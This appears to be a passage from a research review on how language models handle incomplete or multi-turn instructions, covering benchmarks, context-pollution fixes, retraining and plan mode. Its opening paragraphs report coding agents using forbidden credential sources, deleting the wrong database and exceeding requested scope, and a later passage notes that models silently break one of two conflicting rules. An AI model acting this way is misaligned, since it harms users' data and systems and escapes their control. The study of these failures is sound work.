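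One task asks the agent to set the permissions on a directory. The complete task description forbids certain sources of login details, and an agent that uses one fails the rule check even if the final permissions are correct. The test environment includes tools that make such violations possible, which probably makes them more frequent. But an agent that doesn't know about a ban can finish the job without hitting an obstacle, so it has little reason to ask. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate that answering the agents' questions would recover much of the unfinished work but leave most of the rule violations in place.

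*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines the same problem in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, where a wrong command can delete data or stop a service. It uses 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents. Within a group, the system and the safe action stay the same, while the request varies in how clearly it states the aim, how precisely it identifies the target, and how much of the system a mistake could affect. Fixed checks distinguish safe successes, actions on the wrong target, and actions that go further than the request allows. If the agent takes no action, the study records whether it asked, refused, postponed the work or returned an empty reply, since only some of these reflect caution.

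Five combinations of models with Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode all crossed such limits. They mostly acted on the wrong target when the request could refer to more than one. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to clear the old database and two databases fit that description, the agent can clear the wrong one without getting an error message, and only a backup can restore the data. Signs that an action would affect a large part of the system made little difference to the agents' behaviour. Actions that went too far were concentrated among commands that control running services, so a harness could require a person to approve those commands whether or not the agent notices that information is missing.

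## Are details supplied over several turns as good as details given at the start?

When an agent asks a question and gets an answer, it has the missing fact, but the conversation still contains whatever it wrote before. If that earlier text made no difference, a brief description followed by good answers would be as useful as a comprehensive specification. In May 2025, Laban and Hayashi tested this by giving models the same facts either in one message or over several turns. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later research reuses its tasks.

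### Splitting an instruction into pieces

In the full snowball problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user gives the problem in five pieces, with the melting last, a model that answers after the fourth piece will get three hours, which is correct only until the user mentions the melting.

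GPT-4o made the split versions by dividing each instruction into single facts and rewording them as messages a person might type. The first message always gives the general aim. The team then combined all the messages into one, once in order and once shuffled, and dropped the instruction if either version scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers checked every remaining instruction.

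This left 600 instructions of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, school mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries of sets of documents. Models received each one in three ways:

- the original text in one message;
- all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list;
- one piece at a time, with the model replying after each.

The list shows whether the rewording hurts performance. If a model succeeds with both the original and the list but fails when given the same facts turn by turn, spreading them over several turns must be causing the failure.

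GPT-4o mini simulated the user and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting would probably receive details about melting next. But it released a piece even when the model had asked nothing. The experiment therefore tests how well models use late information and provides little evidence about how well they ask for it. The tested model was not told that more details would follow.

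A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and Hayashi scored the model on its best answer, which favours the turn-by-turn setting, where a model can make several attempts.

### Measuring ability and reliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each setting. For N attempts with scores S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ between 0 and 100, the three measures are

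average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on its good attempts, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad attempts. The researchers calculated both measures for each instruction, then averaged them across instructions.

They give an example in which a model tries ten tasks ten times each and every attempt scores either 0 or 100.

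| What the model does | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves nine tasks every time and one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Solves six tasks every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine tasks in six or seven attempts out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the model's average score on ten tasks falls from 90 to 60. If it now fails four of the tasks on every attempt, it has lost some of its ability. If it still solves nine of them, but only on some attempts, it has kept the ability but the user can't rely on it.

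### What happened to 15 models

The study covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models:

- GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI;
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic;
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google;
- Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta;
- DeepSeek-R1, Command A, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 13B.

Every model scored lower on every kind of task when the details came over several turns, and the average loss was 39% of the original score. Rewording explains little of this loss, because models given the same details all at once in a bulleted list averaged 95.1% of the original score. Aptitude, the score on a good attempt, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between a good and a bad attempt at the same instruction, rose by 112%, typically to about 50 points.

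The paper's introduction reports a fall of 25 points, from about 90% to 65%. Its detailed results, which the table averages over the models, imply a larger fall.

| Task | Original | Bulleted list | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
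| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the average score fell from about 84% to 49%. The caption and summary tasks are scored differently, and even good models get low scores on them.

When details came over several turns, GPT-4.1 lost 38% of its score and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36%, about the same as the smaller, weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39%.

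In a smaller test with instructions split into anywhere from one to eight pieces, even two pieces made GPT-4o less reliable. Its unreliability was 19 points when it got everything at once, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Finer splitting therefore seems to have increased unreliability further, although Laban and Hayashi conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference beyond two.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole text at once. This is because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas one late fact changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

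### Early answers and what follows from them

Laban and Hayashi's main explanation is that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer instead of starting again. In one conversation about calories, Llama 3.1 8B first described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It kept revising figures for things it had made up, and finally gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

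The timing of the models' first attempts gives some support to this. On programming and mathematics, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Some of that difference may be an artefact of how turns were counted. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the team counted only the turns that took place, every successful first attempt would fall in the last fifth. The comparison was impossible for the other four kinds of task because the models nearly always attempted an answer straight away.

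Answers also grew as the conversations went on, and by the last attempt they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even programs that passed all their tests were 27% longer than correct programs written from the original text, which suggests that the models added to old code without removing the outdated parts.

Long replies also seem to hurt performance. When the team compared attempts by the same model at the same instruction, those with the shortest replies did better on five of the six kinds of task. On programming they scored 55.3, against 42.5 for those with the longest. A long reply has more room for assumptions, which the model may later treat as if the user had stated them.

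Models also made less use of information given in the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user provides new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% were to documents from the second or third.

Reducing the randomness in the models' replies didn't make them reliable when details came over several turns. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instructions were spread over several turns, it stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's randomness also at its lowest. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

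Adding details later worked much better in the electricity market study, where a person told ChatGPT what was wrong with each draft. In the snowball problem, the simulated user only mentions that snowballs melt, and the model has to realise that its three-hour answer is no longer correct.

### Restating everything and starting afresh

If the problem is that details are scattered across turns, repeating them should help. Laban and Hayashi tried this in two ways on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In the first, the user repeats all earlier details at every turn. In the second, the user ends with a message that lists every detail and tells the model its earlier answers were wrong.

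| Setting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Turn by turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Turn by turn, with a final restatement | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Bulleted list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Original instruction | 93.0% | 86.8% |

The final restatement recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, while repetition at every turn recovered less than a fifth. But the restatement is harder to use in practice, because the software would have to detect when the user has nothing more to add.

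GPT-4o scores 14 points lower with the final restatement than with the bulleted list, even though both put the same facts in one place. The main difference is that the earlier conversation is still in the context when the model reads the restatement. Scattered facts therefore can't be the whole problem, and the model's own earlier answers are the most likely other cause.

Laban and Hayashi therefore advise people to start a new conversation when the current one goes wrong. They suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has told it so far, then pasting the result into a new chat. They didn't test this procedure, but judging by the scores for the bulleted list, it should work if the model gathers the information accurately.

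### Newer models still lose some of the benefit

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 627 instructions of the same kind (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*). The table gives the average drop in score, in points out of 100, from the complete instruction to the turn-by-turn version.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
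| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

When details came over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell about 70% as much as GPT-4o's, a modest improvement for models about two years apart. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's. Scores again fell sharply on tool commands and database queries, and fell least on summaries.

These figures differ from the 2025 ones. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study but only 19 in the later one, even though the later team scored the final answer instead of the best one. They also ran each model at its lowest randomness setting and analysed one conversation per instruction, so the results can't show whether the newer models have become more reliable.

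*Hy-MultiTurn*, a test of long conversations from July 2026, shows the same kind of error in recent models, though it has no version in which the model gets everything at once. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, because the old values were still in its earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 handled such revisions more steadily.

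### Taking the model's own replies away

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors that spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. If this is the problem, hiding the earlier replies from the model is a simple remedy that needs no retraining.

Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. Among tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes to begin with, the overall success rate rose only from about 69% to 75%.

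A second attempt can differ by chance, so not all of those changes are due to the missing replies. The average effect also depended heavily on the task and the model. Scores rose 22 points on tool commands but fell 13 points on programming, perhaps because earlier code is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall.

To test whether the models did better because the conversation was shorter, the team padded the replacement text in 264 conversations to the length of the original replies. The improvement was 6.8 points with padding and 6.9 without, so length was not the reason.

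The team then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But most replacements didn't change the result, and about one in ten made it worse. The harmful replies weren't reliably the earliest or the latest, so a program can't find them by position alone.

Hiding the model's replies also works only if the user's messages make sense without them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations did. A model can't follow a request like "Make the second sentence sharper" if it can't see the sentence.

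### Rebuilding one complete instruction

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), published in November, describes a method that goes further and still needs no retraining. Before the model replies, a second model does three things:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes a single specification from them. For Jay, this would give the rate, the target and the melting together.
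2. It compares the first model's earlier replies with that specification and notes what is right and what is wrong, such as an answer of three hours that ignores the melting.
3. If it finds a problem, it discards the conversation and gives the first model the specification, a record of the work that was right, and the user's latest message.

The clearest test used all 107 database tasks from Laban and Hayashi's collection, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the queries.

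| What the model receives | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 47.7% to 53.3% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the model's replies | 69.2% |
| The rebuilt specification | 75.7% |

Having a second model rebuild the specification worked better than joining the user's messages, so it more than made up for the loss from splitting the details across turns. The second model could see how the database was organised, which may have helped. On 100 programming tasks, rebuilding raised success from 83% to 92%.

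A summary didn't help because it preserved the mistakes. When the researchers told a model to condense the conversation faithfully, without asking it to look for errors, it didn't point out any in its 340 summaries. They also tried the method from *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which condenses the history in the background as a chat gets longer. It scored 60.7%, but it ran in only 6 of the 107 conversations. When they made it start earlier, the score fell to 47.7%. The method may do better on the longer chats it was designed for.

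The specification has to be written from the user's messages alone. In a test with GPT-5 mini on tasks it had mostly failed, the researchers also gave the earlier replies to the model that writes the specification. Success on programming tasks fell from 53% to 11%, below the 16% with no help. The same thing happened with mathematics, though these are single runs on small sets of tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot to summarize what it has been told, because it will also be reading its own mistakes. A user who starts afresh would do better to copy their own messages, or at least to check the chatbot's version before reusing it.

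The gains on mathematics are harder to interpret. In one set of tests, 47% of the second model's notes on mathematics problems already contained the answer, so the first model may only have had to copy it.

Neither hiding nor rebuilding helped agents that use tools. The researchers tested customer-service agents that handle phone-line faults. In these conversations, the results of each check appear only on the agent's side.

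| Model | Whole conversation | Without the agent's turns | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

Without its own earlier turns, the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. An agent arranging the courier's day would have the same problem if it lost the record of the van it had already hired. The rebuilt version keeps a note of such results, but it still scored lower than the whole conversation with all three models. With only 19 tasks in the test, differences of this size could be due to chance.

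### Labels and instructions to wait

A cheaper idea is to keep the conversation and mark what matters in it. Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, give each of the user's messages a relevance score

0.6 × similarity in meaning to the goal + 0.2 × shared words + 0.2 × closeness to the middle

The last term is there because models tend to neglect the middle of a conversation. At the final turn, the model sees every piece again with its score and a label, which is "confirmed" if the score is above average and "uncertain" if not. The method requires no retraining. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all improved on all three kinds of task tested, by up to 37.7%.

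It isn't clear that the labels cause the improvement. The method also repeats every piece at the end, and Laban and Hayashi had already found that repetition alone raised scores by 16 to 18 points. Some of the labels are also odd. In a problem about dance classes, the pieces marked "uncertain" include the question itself and the fact that everyone else takes hip-hop, both of which are needed to solve it.

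Even if early answers are to blame, telling the model to wait has not reliably helped. Laban and Hayashi found that warning a model about missing details and further turns raised scores by only about 1%. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested stronger measures on mathematics problems with five small open models. A rule against answering before the user had stated every necessary value raised Phi-4's success from 61.2% to 67.9%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. When GPT-4o mini decided at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, all five models did worse. When Llama 3.1 8B made that decision for itself, it solved only 4.4% of the problems.

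### Retraining the model

The main result in *Found in Conversation*, published in May 2026, comes from retraining those models. Its authors reasoned that each model could serve as its own teacher, because it can already solve the problem when it gets all the details at once.

In the first stage, the model imitates conversations in which the assistant waits to answer until it has all the details. Some of the assistant's early replies ask for a missing fact, and the rest only note that more information is needed. The final answers are correct answers that the same model gave when it received all the details in one message.

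In the second stage, the original model reads the bulleted list, while the version in training goes through the conversation and writes its own replies along the way. At the final turn both have the same facts. Let p be the probabilities that the original model gives to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), s the probabilities from the version in training, and m the average of the two. Training reduces

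½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(s ‖ m)

averaged over the words of the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the total is zero when the two versions agree exactly. In effect, the model learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a single message.

The next table shows success rates on 103 mathematics problems from Laban and Hayashi's collection. The last column is the share of the loss that training recovered, measured against the bulleted list.

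| Model | Bulleted list, before training | Turn by turn, before | Turn by turn, after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

The smallest model's gain came with a drop in its success rate, from 60.2% to 52.6%, when it got all the details at once in a bulleted list. The other four models' success rates on that list changed by at most 4.4 points.

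Both stages contributed. With imitation alone, Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6%, about 40% of the way to its score on the list. The model reached 60.0% when the second stage used stock replies and 71.7% when it practiced with its own.

What the models learned also carried over to other tasks. After a short further round of training on 96 to 201 examples, Phi-4's success rate on database queries with details given turn by turn rose from 38.5% to 82.2%, close to the 85.0% it had scored with the details in a list. The trained models also coped with users who gave a wrong number and later corrected it. In a small check with 20 problems, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 69.5% with these corrections and 71.0% when the user made no mistakes.

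Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, also retrain the model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and withholding an answer. Users of a commercial chatbot have to wait for its developer to adopt such methods, but an application developer can hide replies or rebuild the instruction without changing the model.

Chen and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 and none larger than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their results show that their method can remove most of the loss in models of that kind. It is not yet known how much of the 14 points that GPT-5.6 Luna still loses could be recovered in the same way.

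In these tests, the simulated user always supplies the next fact, so a model does well if it says little until the end. But Jay might never think to mention that his snowballs melt. A model that had learned to wait might then keep waiting, or treat the details so far as enough and answer "three hours." To find out about the melting, it would need the other kind of training, which teaches models to ask.

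## How reliable is a comprehensive specification?

Jay could avoid the difficulty by mentioning the melting in his first message. Models do better with a complete instruction than with the same facts spread over several turns, so it seems best to write everything down before starting, provided the writer knows what to include and the model acts on all of it. Neither condition is certain to hold. Even a full description left errors in the electricity market study, and SAILOR solved fewer than half of the ComplexLP problems even when the text included every number.

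### What developers' prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that a developer writes once and then uses for thousands of customers. A prompt for a travel adviser might set a friendly tone and forbid bookings but never mention visas, which would affect everyone who asks about a trip abroad.

The team chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. To find out what a good answer needs, they used GPT-4o to extract requirements from published prompts, brainstorm likely failures, and look for shortcomings in smaller models' answers. Three people then marked the requirements they thought important for each task. The team kept 20 per task.

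Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Python scripts or GPT-4.1 mini checked the answers, and a person who reviewed 1,095 of these checks agreed with about 96% of them.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The table shows how this share depends on the requirement.

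| Kind of requirement | Cases where models met it without being told |
|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Concerns content | 39.9% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |
| Came from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from errors in models' answers | 21.5% |

Developers therefore tend to write down what models would do anyway. Only three of the 21 requirements from their prompts applied only to some requests, as a visa warning does, even though models miss that kind most often. The 22.9% figure makes models look better than they are, because the checks count a requirement of this kind as met whenever it doesn't apply.

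A model that meets an unstated requirement today may miss it after a small change. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones. With requirements that conflicted with others left out, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7 to 8 for unstated ones.

Model updates had a similar effect. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions generated from the same prompt became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

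Yang and colleagues published the study in July 2026, but most of the models it tested date from 2024. A check with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same patterns. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met unstated requirements reliably in only 25.1% of cases, so the 41.1% figure is specific to the first three tasks.

### What happens when a prompt states everything

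Stating all the requirements supplies the missing information, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. GPT-4o became 81 percentage points less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to a limited ability to follow many instructions, but the prompt also capped the explanation at 500 words, which may have left little room for analogies.

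Stating more requirements still seems to help overall, even though models become less likely to meet each stated one. On health advice and lesson planning, models met about 84% of the stated requirements and 60% of the unstated ones, which comes to roughly 14 out of 20 when the prompt stated half. When it stated 19, they met 78.5%, which comes to 15 or 16 out of 20.

The total is little comfort to someone who needs every requirement met. If a model meets each of k requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability

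pᵏ

At p = 0.98, the chance of meeting every requirement is 82% for ten requirements and 45% for 40. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured actual rates by asking models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules set things like the length, the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay followed every rule, and each figure is based on 160 essays.

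| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

If the rules fail independently, Sonnet 5's results imply a per-rule success rate of 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. So a longer list gives the model more chances to fail and also makes it less likely to follow each rule. Formatting the rules as bullets, plain lines, prose or a table made no consistent difference.

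Models do much better on other tests. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked for business reports containing up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of them. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for agents, found that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words even when there were 5,000. That still leaves 50 words missing, and Eliav would have scored the report as a failure. Including a word is also one of the easiest instructions to follow.

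How reliably a model follows a long specification depends heavily on the kind of instructions in it. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints, many of them deliberately awkward, such as avoiding a common letter. As the list grew, compliance with constraints on structure, such as an exact number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on vocabulary. GPT-5.5, the best model, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven.

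These numbers mostly concern the form of a text, which the model has to keep counting or checking as it writes, and they don't set a limit on how many facts a task description can hold. Each fact in an optimisation problem has a place in the mathematics, and ChatGPT's first draft from the comprehensive market specification contained 28 of the 29 components. *AGENTIF* (2025), which is closer to ordinary work, collected instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the very long ones perfectly.

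Giving instructions in stages can work better than giving them all at once. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that models followed coding instructions more often when they received them over several turns, perhaps because each turn allowed a targeted revision. The improvement was about eight points on one set of tasks, but the code was no more likely to work.

### Stating only what the model needs to hear

If models meet some requirements by default and lose track of others in a long list, a shorter prompt might do better. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and prompts that stated 19 requirements. They let a program decide which ones to keep. Let rᵢ be 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the choice of r₁, …, rₙ that maximises

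f(r₁, …, rₙ) = average success on all the requirements, stated or not

With 19 requirements there are over half a million possible choices, so the program tries a few and uses the results to guess which to try next.

The team compared this with three ways of rewriting the prompt. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites it without testing the result. COPRO tries several versions and keeps the one with the best overall grade. A modified COPRO grades each version by checking every requirement separately.

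| Method | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO with separate checks | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Choosing what to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.8 points averages the last two methods. Choosing what to state gained 3.8 points by itself, about three-quarters of it from product descriptions, and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. The separate checks gained 5.8 points, partly because that method used more testing. On code explanations, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2 points of it when given the same amount of testing.

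This kind of selective omission differs from a brief description because the developer still has the full list of requirements and checks every item, so they can restore a requirement to the prompt if the model stops meeting it after an update. Someone with one courier to route has no such checks, and would do better to say that the courier must return to the depot than to rely on the model's default.

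### Nobody can write down what they haven't thought of

Developers mostly discover a missing requirement by reading answers and noticing that something is wrong. Suppose it matters for a share a of requests, the model breaks it in a share b of those, and the developer notices with probability c. To find it with probability s, the developer has to read

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − a·b·c)

answers. If one customer in five is travelling abroad, the model forgets the visa half the time and the developer never overlooks the mistake, it takes 29 answers to be 95% sure of finding the gap. After a change of model, the developer would have to start reading again.

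In May 2026, *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues) tested whether an agent could review the specification instead, using design proposals from five large open-source projects (Kubernetes, React, Rust, TVM and vLLM). Contributors to these projects publish a proposal for a major change, and other experts criticise it before anyone writes the code. The agent gets the original proposal, the project's code and all earlier proposals with their discussions. It has to list the proposal's defects, which may be omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies or errors.

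The answer key is the list of defects that the experts raised at the time. A panel of language models rated the defects' importance, and defects with broad support count double. An agent may list about 25% more defects than the key contains, so it can list 13 for a key of ten. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared the lists twice, and a match required three of the four votes.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 44.4%, with two Claude agents close behind. All the agents did better on the defects with broad support. The score could be too low, because a sound criticism that no expert made gets no credit. It could also favour GPT-5.4, which served as one of the judges. Without scores for individual human reviewers, 44.4% is hard to judge, since one expert reading alone would also miss points that a community found. Still, an author who relied on such a review would start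 work with many of the known defects unfixed.

### Conflicts, upkeep and reading time

Adding requirements to a specification also makes conflicts between them more likely. Yang and colleagues found that in 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered success on the other by more than five points. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow conflicted with asking for a description of error handling. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that such conflicts help explain why performance falls as the number of instructions grows from two to ten.

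Sometimes no answer can satisfy both instructions. Vasileva included prompts that ban the letter "e" but require the word "telephone". Models included the word in 73% of these cases and never followed the ban. If a long specification contains a hidden contradiction, the model may therefore pick which rule to break and give the user an answer that looks ordinary.

Writing and checking a specification also take time. The best account of this comes from spec-driven development, a programming practice in which a written specification guides a coding agent and stays in the project's files. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, read Reddit discussions, and found over 470,000 specification files in public projects, 92% of them new in 2026. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used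 two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly.

Most people who used these tools, rather than made them, read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. The specifications also went out of date. If a specification lists a login expiry of 30 minutes and a later change to the program makes it 60, an agent that reads the old specification will use the wrong number. An automatic check can show that the specification and the program differ, but not which is right.

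### What a written record offers

Despite these faults, a specification has advantages over a conversation. It keeps the intended task in one place, where a colleague can review it before work begins. The user can also give the same text to another model later, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the stated requirements will carry over better than the unstated ones. A specification also protects against silent assumptions on every point it covers, even if the model is bad at noticing gaps.

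*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that engineers should mainly review the specification, because an agent can regenerate the code from it at any time. It also acknowledges that an error in the specification spreads to every program made from it. If the shop owner's specification mistakenly has the courier return to the depot, three models that follow it faithfully will all plan that return, and their agreement will make the plan look correct.

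### Letting the model draft and the person approve

Many coding tools now take a middle course, often called plan mode. The agent reads the files without changing anything, asks clarifying questions, and writes a plan that the user can correct before the work starts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the plan covers the goal, the context, the files to change or create, the steps, the tests and the risks. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments, and the agent can write a new one if it runs into something unexpected later. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit do much the same with a longer specification.

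If the agent's plan includes the line "the courier returns to the depot at 17:00", the owner can delete that line before the agent hires a van. This works only if the agent wrote the assumption down and the owner reads that far.

The draft may also contain little more information from the user than the original brief. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote many of the specifications, and found 27 prompts asking for a specification. Half of these prompts had 120 words or fewer, and one consisted of "you can write the spec". Whatever the agent adds beyond the prompt is a guess until somebody checks it. Only 39% of the lines that students and agents added came from changes that pointed to an existing specification.

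### Experiments on planning first

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that tried the method for months concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of plan mode at Microsoft. Twenty-four people each did two spreadsheet tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. They used plan mode for one task and an agent that started work immediately for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered both.

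| Average per task | Plan mode | Immediate start |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements the person stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share stated in reply to a question | 37% | 1% |
| Share stated after seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |
| Messages spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Tokens the model produced | 11,000 | 17,000 |

People stated the same number of requirements with or without plan mode, but they stated them earlier with it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and preferred plan mode on most measures. Fourteen of the 24 accepted the first plan without changes.

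The finished spreadsheets had similar contents in both conditions. These tasks had no right answer and took about ten minutes, so a missing requirement could do little harm and was easy to add afterwards. The result may not hold for a task where the agent sends emails or spends money along the way.

Planning alone does not seem to fill gaps in instructions. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), agents with partial instructions and nobody to consult wrote a plan and then carried it out. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate stayed at 3.1%, while Kimi K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. Vasileva likewise found that planning before writing did not help models meet more constraints at once.

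But a plan with useful content can help. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared agents given fixed planning information with agents given irrelevant text instead. On 23 retail tasks, the planning information raised success by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. In the study of games, apps and websites, programs improved when the model questioned a simulated user before writing the requirements document. These results suggest that the benefit comes more from the information in the plan than from the act of planning.

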